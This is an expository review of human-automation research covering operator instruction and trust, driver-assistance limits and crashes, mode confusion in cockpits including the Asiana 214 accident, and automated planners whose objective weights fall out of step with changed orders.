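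Most players considered the agent's two formulas too complex to use. Applying them would have meant counting unknown targets in each quarter of the map while flying an aircraft. Players also had little need for the formulas, which only mattered in Auto mode. All three groups spent more than 70% of their time in Priorities mode, where the player makes the choices that the formulas would otherwise determine. The last quiz question tested one of the formulas with a lead of six targets, one short of the threshold, and fewer than half of the documentation group got it right.

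Eight readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply even the useful parts of the document. Prior knowledge may also have interfered. Among the instructed players, those with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 on the quiz, and those without averaged 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced players expected the agent to behave like other programs they knew. However, the subgroups were small, and in the control group the experienced players did better than the inexperienced ones.

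Some players kept to their habits regardless of what they learned about the agent. Seven sent it so many commands that they neglected their own aircraft, while others never sent it any. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free exploration. That seems sensible given the weaknesses of each method, but they did not test the combination.

### Seeing what an adviser works from

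Operators may also notice a system's limits without being told, if they can see the information behind its advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online experiments that tested this, with 90 participants each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path. Six charts described the path, including its speed, heating and landing confidence. Participants made an initial choice, saw an "AI Mission Computer" recommendation, and then made a final decision.

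The researchers scripted the computer's recommendations. In the first experiment it was right about all ten landings. In the second it was right about 60% of them and failed under particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose. Some participants saw only the six charts. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. Some of this second group also had to answer questions about what they saw.

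When the computer was always right, context improved people's initial choices. Before seeing its recommendation, participants without context agreed with the computer 60% to 85% of the time, and those with context agreed 80% to 95% of the time. But participants without context often changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, so final decisions in every group matched the computer's, and were therefore correct, about 90% of the time.

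Context mattered more when the computer was unreliable. As participants received more context, their final agreement with wrong recommendations fell significantly, towards 40% (p = 0.0006). Their agreement with correct recommendations tended to rise, so overall agreement did not change significantly.

Overall agreement can hide an improvement. In an invented example, 60% of a system's recommendations are right. Without context, a participant accepts 85% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With context, they accept 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, but their overall agreement barely changes, from 75% to 73%.

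| | Average number of recommendations accepted | Average number of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 5.1 + 2.4 = 7.5 | 5.1 + 1.6 = 6.7 |
| With context | 5.7 + 1.6 = 7.3 | 5.7 + 2.4 = 8.1 |

Agreement hardly changes, but the participant makes 1.4 more correct decisions. An organisation that counts only how often its staff override a system could miss this kind of improvement.

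Srivastava and colleagues suggest that context improved participants' mental model of the computer, but it may simply have made them better at judging landings. Under the acceptance rule from the previous section, that would raise the value of deciding for oneself, whatever the participant believed about the computer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate awareness of the situation from the mental model. Participants with context also had the advantage of seeing the computer's verdict on the landing conditions, which was always right, even in the second experiment.

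The researchers had also designed the computer's errors so that beginners could detect them, which made them unusually easy to catch. Context required more mental effort in both experiments. It changed which recommendations participants accepted but did not significantly change how much they trusted the computer's abilities. This fits Lee and See's observation that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

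### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Instruction can also change operators' general attitude to a system without helping them judge particular cases. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid.

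At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation could therefore correct under-reliance on a good aid, but could also cause over-reliance on a poor one.

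An explanation of why an aid makes errors doesn't tell the operator how often it makes them. Suppose two aids both mistake tree shadows for soldiers, one on 1 slide in 20 and the other on 10 in 20. "It sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers" is true of both, and makes each error look like an understandable exception. The explanation helps with decisions only if the operator can recognise the slides with misleading shadows and treat them differently. An operator who can't do that needs to know how often the aid is wrong and how often they would be wrong without it.

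*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) reviews Dzindolet's experiments and reports that continuous feedback on how the aid performed relative to the participants eliminated disuse. Participants learned to rely on an aid that was better than they were, even without seeing its individual decisions.

### What drivers keep from the manual

Driving is a harder test of instruction because drivers may have to apply what they were told within seconds, after a long period in which the car needed no help. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for driving.

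The *operational design domain* of a driving feature is the set of conditions its makers designed it to work in, such as road types, speed ranges, weather and times of day. It is one part of the feature's design limits.

A feature can still fail inside its operational design domain. For example, a car travelling at a permitted speed on a dry motorway may fail to brake for a stationary vehicle. A Level 4 car must handle such situations without human help, but in a Level 2 car the driver has to notice the failure and brake. A Level 2 driver who knows the domain perfectly therefore knows when to switch the feature on, but not when they will need to intervene.

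Drivers can also confuse features with similar names. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) counted 39 car models with "lane centring" and another 147 with "lane keeping". Lane centring steers continuously and can usually follow curves, while lane keeping steers only when the car is about to leave its lane and often can't handle curves.

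The dissertation *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes an experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013) that tested how the first description of a system affects drivers over time. The system was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can't handle every situation. Each of the 51 drivers received one of three descriptions: a correct one, one that left out all the potential problems, or one that added problems that would never occur. All the drivers then used the same system to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks.

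As drivers gained experience, the three groups' mental models converged towards that of the correctly informed group. Failures did not damage trust when drivers knew about them beforehand. Trust rose steadily among drivers given the correct description, and it also rose, from a lower starting point, among those whose description contained extra problems. Among drivers whose description had left out the problems, trust fell steadily and did not recover.

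The study also measured whether drivers used what they knew, by recording how much of a visual task they did while driving. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers who knew nothing about the limits did so only after they had experienced the problem once. In this case, instruction improved drivers' mental model of the system, and the better model changed how they divided their attention before anything went wrong.

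But the warnings wore off when drivers never experienced the problems they had read about. Those problems tended to disappear from the drivers' mental models, and by the second drive they were already less alert to them. For the group with the incorrect description, this was an improvement, because the problems did not exist. A driver whose car has a real but rare failure would forget it in the same way.

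Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues found the same thing on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, a study of 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control. According to the dissertation, the drivers read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours of driving, but they still tended to forget limits they had not encountered. The dissertation recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically, perhaps on the car's displays.

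### When drivers know the limits and do not act

Russell and colleagues varied what drivers were led to expect of a car separately from what it could do. They modified a 2015 Infiniti so that its steering feature could run at high or low capability. In training, they told each of 96 drivers that the feature had either high or low capability, and for some drivers this was wrong. The drivers used the car on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video. Halfway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

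On public roads, drivers who had been told in training that the car was highly capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whatever the car could actually do. The training therefore changed how much they relied on the car, but it had no detectable effect on how quickly they responded to a surprise event. After that event, drivers in all groups were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, although their trust ratings did not change significantly.

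Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle, although they were attentive and looking ahead. They told the researchers that they wanted to "see what the car would do." Waiting was risky, but it was not necessarily based on a false belief, because their cruise control could slow the car in this situation.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that some drivers waited too long to intervene even after being told the system's limits. In three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars, 106 people supervised a car with highly reliable automation. The researchers explained the system's limits and the drivers' responsibility to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed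 while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. A driver may know that the system can't handle every obstacle and still expect it to handle this one, particularly after half an hour without a failure. The 28% figure shows that instructions, open eyes and hands on the wheel together are not enough to prevent these crashes. The instructions may still have helped, since uninstructed drivers might have crashed more often.

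In a simulator experiment by Itoh, which Russell and colleagues describe, some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a vehicle that was already stationary, which it could not do. Itoh attributes this to the drivers having repeatedly seen the system respond correctly when a moving vehicle ahead slowed to a stop. The two situations look much alike to the driver.

More accurate knowledge seems to help in some emergencies. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. The study had only 26 participants, but unlike much earlier research, it included experienced users.

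People may also act on a limit more readily when they can respond with a simple routine. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Bliss and Acton, who told drivers beforehand how reliable their collision alarms would be. Drivers whose alarms were right only half the time responded to fewer of them, but they checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving and collided less often than drivers whose alarms were always right. Because the alarms actually differed in reliability, the drivers may have learned as much from experience as from the briefing.

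Drivers also act later when they supervise a car than when they drive it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers began their first manoeuvre in response to a hazard significantly later with partial automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to. A supervising driver has a reason to wait, because the car may respond by itself. Even an accurate list of the car's limits doesn't show the driver how long to wait before deciding that the car won't respond.

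### What crash investigations add

Outside experiments, many drivers receive very little instruction. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how people often get driver assistance only because it comes with a newer car, or through a software update that includes written notes but no test. Other sources can be poor substitutes for instruction. When Russell and colleagues searched YouTube for "Tesla Autopilot", the first page of results included several videos of drivers ignoring warnings about the system's limits.

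According to Kahn and colleagues, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly a thousand crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It also concluded that Autopilot's design was not sufficient to keep drivers engaged.

Crash records like these show that the failures seen on test tracks also occur in traffic and kill people, but not how common such failures are among all Autopilot users. The records also rarely show what the driver knew, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the driver misunderstood the system or understood it and took the risk.

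Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot shortly before the system's first fatal US accident, in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits because he was immersed in emails and calls, and added that this was "not a recommended use." He knew the rule, and another half hour of instruction would probably not have changed what he did.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software. The update made alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on the steering feature, Autosteer. It could also eventually suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with a written summary that drivers could skip, but no training. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into Autosteer and the update. That November, Kahn and colleagues wrote that it was not yet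 clear how well the changes worked.

They recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of such systems. A test might stop people from using a feature they misunderstand, and Beggiato and Krems's results suggest that accurate information would make new users more alert. But the drivers in those studies forgot limits they never encountered, so a single test at the time of purchase would not be enough. A written test also would not identify drivers like those on Volvo's track, who had heard about the limits and were looking at the obstacle. An examiner would have to test them in a car whose automation fails to find out whether they would brake.

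## How operators lose track of which decisions the system controls

An operator can know all of a system's limits and still misjudge what it is doing, because many systems follow different rules in different modes. The crew of the Royal Majesty did not know that their ship was using dead reckoning, though they may well have known that dead reckoning drifts.

This kind of mode confusion begins when the system changes mode and the operator does not notice or understand the change. The same input now has a different effect, or the system's silence has a different meaning. The operator still expects the system to behave as it did in the old mode, and acts or waits accordingly. This can happen without any part of the system failing. In October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa and sank the next day. An official inquiry found that the bridge crew had failed to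 recognise that the autopilot was on.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on it. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who wanted the angle but had the display in vertical speed mode would descend about four times too fast.

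Silence can be just as ambiguous. If a speed controller is silent both while it holds the speed and after it has stopped, the pilot can't tell from a quiet cockpit whether it is still holding the speed.

### Changes that nobody ordered

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. A user who had lost track of the mode had to act before anything could go wrong. Sarter and Woods argue that newer automation also allows errors of omission, because it changes mode without an immediate command. An operator who misses the change can make a mistake by doing nothing. For example, an aircraft's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, changes mode when it reaches a target altitude. It also switches modes to protect the aircraft if a pilot orders too steep a climb, abandoning the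 ordered rate of climb to keep the airspeed safe.

Some changes fall between the two types, because the operator triggers them without meaning to. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot had put it into a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to check the mode display. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

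Whether an operator "commanded" a change therefore depends on what they meant to do, and knowing that they touched a control is not enough to tell. A flight recorder shows the selected altitude and the mode that followed, but investigators have to reconstruct what the pilot intended.

### What airline pilots failed to predict

Sarter and Woods collected airline pilots' reports of times the automation had surprised them, and watched pilots train for their first highly automated aircraft. They then built the problems they found into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown that model on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. During quiet phases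 of the hour-long flight, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do next, or how they would handle an emergency.

| Question or task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Name the two main mode indications during the take-off roll | 15 could not name both |
| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available | 15 did not know |
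| Say what happens if the ordered climb is too steep | 11 did not know |
| Switch off the automatic approach mode | 7 knew no method, and 7 more mixed working methods with useless ones |

The autothrottle automatically moves the engines' thrust levers. Early in the take-off roll, it pushes them forward to take-off thrust, and does so again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots it changes mode, after which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Pulling the levers back is therefore enough at 70 knots but not at 40. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised they had left it out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four pilots who had answered correctly, one was following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

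Three pilots knew which modes the autothrottle went through, and would have passed a written test on them, but did not apply this knowledge to the aborted take-off. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

The researchers also cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of the failure was that the corresponding symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

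Seven pilots made a different mistake about what was controlling the aircraft. They entered a new target, such as an altitude, without switching on a mode that would take the aircraft there, and then wondered why it did not respond. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots did this. Sarter and Woods compare entering a target to giving a colleague a new altitude, which the colleague would understand as an instruction to fly there.

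The other pilots had learned some ways to keep track from experience. When traffic forced an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots reprogrammed the mode they were already using. They said that switching to another mode and back made it harder to follow which modes and targets were active. At low altitude, where they had less time, most chose simpler modes that respond only to direct commands.

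These habits also kept the pilots from noticing gaps in their knowledge. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, so ordinary flights gave them little reason to doubt their understanding. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Players of the Marvin game could correct their mental models because every error immediately cost them money, but a pilot who never aborts a take-off at 40 knots gets no such feedback.

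The researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble, so the failure rates do not show how often pilots get confused on ordinary flights. Several of the results are spoken answers, and a pilot who felt the levers move forward under his hand might have worked out the reason in time. The sample was small, and all the pilots were volunteers flying one type of aircraft. Sarter and Woods attribute the failures to gaps in the pilots' mental models and to displays that make the modes hard to follow, but every pilot had the same displays, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

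### Running the machine and the operator's model together

Sarter and Woods found these confusions in a simulator study with 20 pilots. Around 2000, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method that can find some of them on paper. The analyst describes the machine, the task, the interface, and everything the manual and training teach the operator about the machine. The analyst then checks whether the interface, manual, and training give the operator enough information to do the task correctly.

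The analyst writes both the machine and the operator's model of it as *state machines*. A state machine is a list of states with rules for which event leads from one to the next. If the machine is in state q and event e happens, its next state is δ(q, e). The operator, who believes that the machine is in state p, moves to a new belief ε(p, e). An event that the operator does not see, or does not think important, leaves p unchanged. The analyst runs the two together as a pair:

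(q, p) → (δ(q, e), ε(p, e))

The analyst starts from a pair in which the machine and the operator agree, follows every possible event, and lists every pair that can occur. The analyst then marks the pairs in which the two differ on something that matters for the task.

An imaginary unmanned boat has three modes. In *Manual*, the operator steers. In *Route*, the boat follows a planned route. In *Avoid*, it steers around other vessels. A button switches between Manual and Route. If another vessel comes within 200 metres while the boat is in Route, the boat switches itself to Avoid. It stays there until the operator presses the button, which returns it to Route. The screen does not show the mode, and the user guide describes only Manual and Route. The switch to Avoid is the hidden transition. Suppose what matters is whether the operator or the boat is steering.

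| Event | Boat's mode | Operator's belief | Who is steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | Manual | The operator, as believed |
| Operator presses the button | Route | Route | The boat, as believed |
| A vessel comes within 200 metres | Avoid | Route | The boat, as believed |
| Operator presses the button to take over | Route | Manual | The boat, but the operator believes they are |
| Operator presses the button to hand back control | Manual | Route | Nobody, but the operator believes the boat is |

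The hidden transition is harmless at first because the boat is steering in both Route and Avoid. The disagreement appears one press later. After one more press, nobody is steering, and the operator has no reason to take the controls.

Three modes and two possible beliefs make six pairs, all of which can occur. The operator is wrong about who is steering in three of them: (Route, Manual), (Manual, Route) and (Avoid, Manual). Pressing the button in (Avoid, Manual) leads to (Route, Route), so the confusion can also end by accident. The operator might then remember that the boat behaved oddly but never find out why.

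The analyst can then change the design and repeat the analysis. If pressing the button in Avoid leads to Manual, only (Manual, Manual), (Route, Route) and (Avoid, Route) can occur. The operator is right about who is steering in all three, even without knowing that Avoid exists, so the designers don't need to add anything to the instructions or the display.

That result holds only for the question the analyst asked. If the operator also has to tell headquarters which course the boat is on, (Avoid, Route) becomes a disagreement too, and the operator needs to know about the third mode. The same search can also reveal controls with effects the manual leaves out, and controls the manual lists but that do nothing in some modes.

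### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 carrying 307 people struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called FLCH SPD ("flight level change speed"), which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. That altitude was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB investigator Bramble said the pilot had set the altitude less than a minute earlier and had apparently forgotten it.

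The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the instructor beside him, and the observer in the cockpit all missed the change.

| What the pilot did | What he expected | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected FLCH SPD | A faster descent | Started a climb towards 3,000 feet |
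| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | Automatic speed control would resume afterwards | Changed to HOLD and left the levers at idle |
| Left the levers alone as the speed fell | The autothrottle would wake up and keep a safe minimum speed | Nothing, because the wake-up feature does not work in HOLD |

The two expectations about speed come from Bramble's account. The pilot was right that the wake-up feature exists. It normally switches on the autothrottle when the airspeed has been below a set minimum for one second, but it does not do so in the mode in which he was counting on it. FlightGlobal reports that he told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained speed.

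Another mode change could have saved the aircraft even if no one had understood it. The 777 has two flight directors, one for each pilot, which display steering guidance. If both had been switched off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. Control of the aircraft's speed therefore depended on the order in which the pilots moved these switches, which they were doing for a different purpose. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew followed the practice loosely, and the two were never off together.

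At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly. The engines were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules called for the crew to abandon the landing. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

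The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanaged descent, unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. It also found that the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation. Contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director systems, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The NTSB called for a simpler design, better training, more practice in flying by hand, and an alert that accounts for height and engine response as well as speed. The existing low-speed warning was meant for cruising flight.

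Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but put more of the blame on the aircraft. According to the trade publication AIN (2014), the airline told the NTSB that the autothrottle's logic was inconsistent and its warnings inadequate. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Asiana thought the autothrottle should have maintained the speed even in HOLD. KQED also reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

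The pilot's false belief about HOLD explains why he left the thrust levers at idle, but not why three people failed to react to an airspeed display that was working properly. The NTSB attributes that failure to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. The false belief probably made it more likely, because someone who is sure that a machine is holding the speed has less reason to check it.

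Other pilots had misunderstood the system in the same way, which makes the pilot's account more credible despite the obvious motive to blame the machine for the crash. The NTSB found similar gaps in understanding among other Asiana pilots, and FlightGlobal mentions further cases among pilots of the 777 and the newer 787. According to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014), the problem was well enough known among 777 pilots that they called it the "FLCH trap".

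### Does the term explain anything?

Calling an error "mode confusion" can rename it without explaining it. Investigators find that a pilot acted as if the autothrottle were holding the speed and conclude that he had lost awareness of the mode, but their evidence for this is the same behavior they are trying to explain. Used this way, the term fits any accident in which someone misjudged a machine, and no finding could count against it. It also directs attention to the pilot's state of mind, which nobody can inspect, when anyone with the documents could examine the autothrottle's logic.

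Wang and Pinto (2023) acknowledge in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that states such as situational awareness and trust are hard to define precisely or measure directly, and that their status is controversial. They still defend these concepts because they have proved useful in engineering models.

The argument is no longer circular when there is evidence of the operator's beliefs apart from the error itself. Sarter and Woods asked pilots which mode indications they expected before those indications appeared, so a pilot could reveal a false belief without making a flying error. Their results also show that the concept does not explain every error. Three pilots knew the autothrottle's modes but did not use that knowledge. Their problem was different from that of pilots who had never understood the modes, and they would need different training.

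Using Degani and Heymann's method, an analyst who has only the boat's logic and its manual can list the three bad pairs before anyone launches the boat or makes an error. The analyst can also identify the shortest series of events that leads to one of them: a press, a passing vessel and another press. This prediction can be tested in a simulator. If operators misjudged who was steering no more often after that series than after any other, the analysis would have found a mismatch that makes no difference to people.

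The method predicts where an operator who believes the manual would go wrong, but it does not estimate how many operators will. Some will have learned about the hidden mode from colleagues, as many 777 pilots learned about the trap. Others will have forgotten what they read, as drivers forgot warnings about problems they never encountered. The model also leaves out fatigue and workload.

Larger systems are also harder to analyze. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe formal verification as a way to prove that an "appropriately scaled" model has or lacks some property. The boat had six pairs to check. Ten subsystems with four modes each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million, before the analyst adds the operator's beliefs. Analysts therefore have to simplify the model, and may leave out the interaction that matters.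 An analysis of the 777's autothrottle that omitted the flight director switches would have missed one of the ways the autothrottle regains control of the speed.

The step that mattered most on flight 214 came when the pilot pulled the levers to idle in FLCH SPD. The autothrottle went to HOLD, but the pilot expected it to go back to controlling the speed. Boeing's engineers knew what the autothrottle would do, but finding out what pilots expected required asking them, as Sarter and Woods had done in a 737 simulator 20 years earlier.

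## What happens when the goal changes but the system's objective does not

The pilot of flight 214 got into trouble partly because he was wrong about what his autothrottle would do. But even an operator who predicts a system perfectly can get a bad result if headquarters has changed the goal and nobody has changed the system's objective.

An automated planner rates each possible plan on several measures, multiplies each rating s by a weight w, and adds up the results:

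S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The system recommends the plan with the highest weighted total. The weights set how much each measure matters, and they stay the same until somebody changes them, even if the operator receives new orders.

### How the best plan becomes the wrong one

Suppose a planner for unmanned vehicles rates plans from 0 to 1 on coverage (how much area they would search) and tracking (how well they would follow targets already found). Plan A spreads the vehicles out and scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.2 for tracking. Plan B keeps them near known targets and scores 0.3 for coverage and 0.9 for tracking. The mission starts as a search, so coverage has a weight of 1.0 and tracking a weight of 0.05. Headquarters then orders the operator to stop searching and track the known targets, which calls for swapping the two weights.

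| | Score with search weights | Score with tracking weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.910 | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.245 |
| Plan B | 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.345 | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.915 |

If nobody changes the weights, the planner keeps recommending plan A with a score of 0.910. Under the new order, that plan is worth about a quarter as much as plan B.

Overriding the planner once may not be enough. If the operator switches to plan B by hand, the planner scores it at 0.345 and calculates that plan A would be 164% better. In OPS-USERS, the replanning button would then turn green, prompting an operator who had just carried out the order to undo it. The predicted gain comes entirely from the outdated weights, but on the screen it looks like a strong recommendation.

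The planner's arithmetic is right, and its forecasts of coverage and tracking may be exact. An operator who checked those forecasts against events would have good reason to trust it. To find the problem, the operator would have to compare the planner's weights with the current orders.

Outdated weights can still produce a good plan, which makes them harder to notice. A third plan that scored 0.95 on both measures would win under any weights. Plan A beats plan B whenever coverage has more than 7/6 the weight of tracking, so weights can also be somewhat wrong without changing the choice between those two. An operator could work with the wrong objective for hours and see only sensible recommendations until coverage and tracking conflicted.

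### When a mistake becomes more expensive

New orders can also change how serious a mistake is. That changes the acceptance threshold, (v + l)/(g + l), which is the lowest probability of being correct at which the operator should accept an answer.

Suppose the boat classifier labels a boat, and labels of this kind are right 90% of the time. The operator can accept the label or send a patrol to check.

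| Orders | Gain (g) | Loss (l) | Value of sending a patrol (v) | Threshold | Best choice at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boats in the area | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | Accept the label |
| Attack hostile boats | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.95 | Send the patrol |
| Count the boats, with patrols needed elsewhere | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.60 | Accept the label |

When the orders change from counting to attacking, the average value of accepting the label falls from 0.5 points to −1. An operator who keeps accepting such labels is over-relying on the classifier, even though the classifier has not changed. When patrols are scarce, the threshold falls, and an operator who still insists on 80% is under-relying on the classifier.

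Some systems' answers also depend on assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake is. The boat classifier labels a boat "hostile" when the probability that it is hostile is above 0.5. This cut-off is best when missing a hostile boat is as bad as calling a harmless one hostile. If the second mistake becomes nine times as bad as the first, the cut-off should be 0.9. Until somebody changes it, a boat with a probability of 0.7 still gets the label "hostile". An operator can correct for this only if they can see the probability as well as the label.

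These calculations show what operators should do, but not whether people under time pressure adjust their thresholds when the orders change.

### Goals that nobody entered

Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, trace conflicts between operators and automated planners to the way people specify goals. Their work was part of a US Navy effort to automate missions for unmanned vehicles. Experts who tried the Navy's planning software sometimes questioned its plans. They struggled to describe a mission in the form the software required and to understand why it planned as it did.

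Linegang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of goals. *Explicit* goals are the ones the operator enters, such as identifying threats in a region. *Implicit* goals are ones the operator has in mind but does not enter, such as keeping the enemy unaware of the mission. *Pre-programmed* goals are part of the software, such as saving fuel. The operator judges the mission by the explicit and implicit goals, while the software plans for the explicit and pre-programmed ones.

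For example, an automated planner might send a drone on a short route past a coastal radar. The route covers the region and saves fuel, so it meets the planner's objectives. The operator sees that the enemy will detect the drone and sends it on a longer route around the radar. The planner calculates that this wastes fuel and proposes the short route again. The operator and the planner keep undoing each other's corrections, and the operator may conclude that the planner is faulty.

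The operator's goals and the system's built-in goals can also coincide for a while. On a long patrol, the operator may want to save fuel, which is also a goal built into the planner's formula, so the built-in goal causes no trouble. If headquarters then orders the drones to reach a sinking ship as fast as possible, that goal conflicts with the order. Entering the new order correctly may not help, because the operator can't remove a goal that the designers built in and may not know it exists.

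Linegang and colleagues therefore criticise a common approach to display design, in which designers ask experts what information they need and then emphasise it. The resulting display shows the operator's own goals well but makes the pre-programmed ones even less prominent. They propose organising the display around all the purposes of the mission, which for reconnaissance are gathering intelligence, staying secret and protecting the vehicles. A commander might accept detection much more readily than the loss of a vehicle, while a planner might avoid both equally, so the proposed display draws separate boundaries for the two dangers.

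Linegang and colleagues did not test their model in an experiment. They showed their display ideas to several groups of experts. Experts familiar with the Navy's automation were generally positive, while those less familiar with it also criticised some of the underlying ideas. The researchers used their own model to interpret this criticism. Because the model predicts that experts will dislike features connected with pre-programmed goals, the researchers withheld judgement on those features. They may be right, but on this reading both praise and criticism support the model. A better test would be to show the built-in goals to only half of a group of operators, then compare how many unsuitable plans each half rejects.

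Operators have complained of conflicts between their goals and the system's objective. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) quotes frustrated participants from an earlier OPS-USERS experiment, one of whom wrote that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do." Clare also describes work by Hanson and others on scheduling drones, in which operators thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimisation. If that is typical, operators may know exactly what they want but be unable to give it a numerical value.

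### Letting operators set the weights

One remedy is to let operators change the objective themselves, and another is to have the machine infer the new goal from what the operator does. In a six-person study, Forest and others tried the first approach in planning before a mission. The participants already knew the targets and their values and risks. The algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds for each search, and the whole planning process could take 15 minutes.

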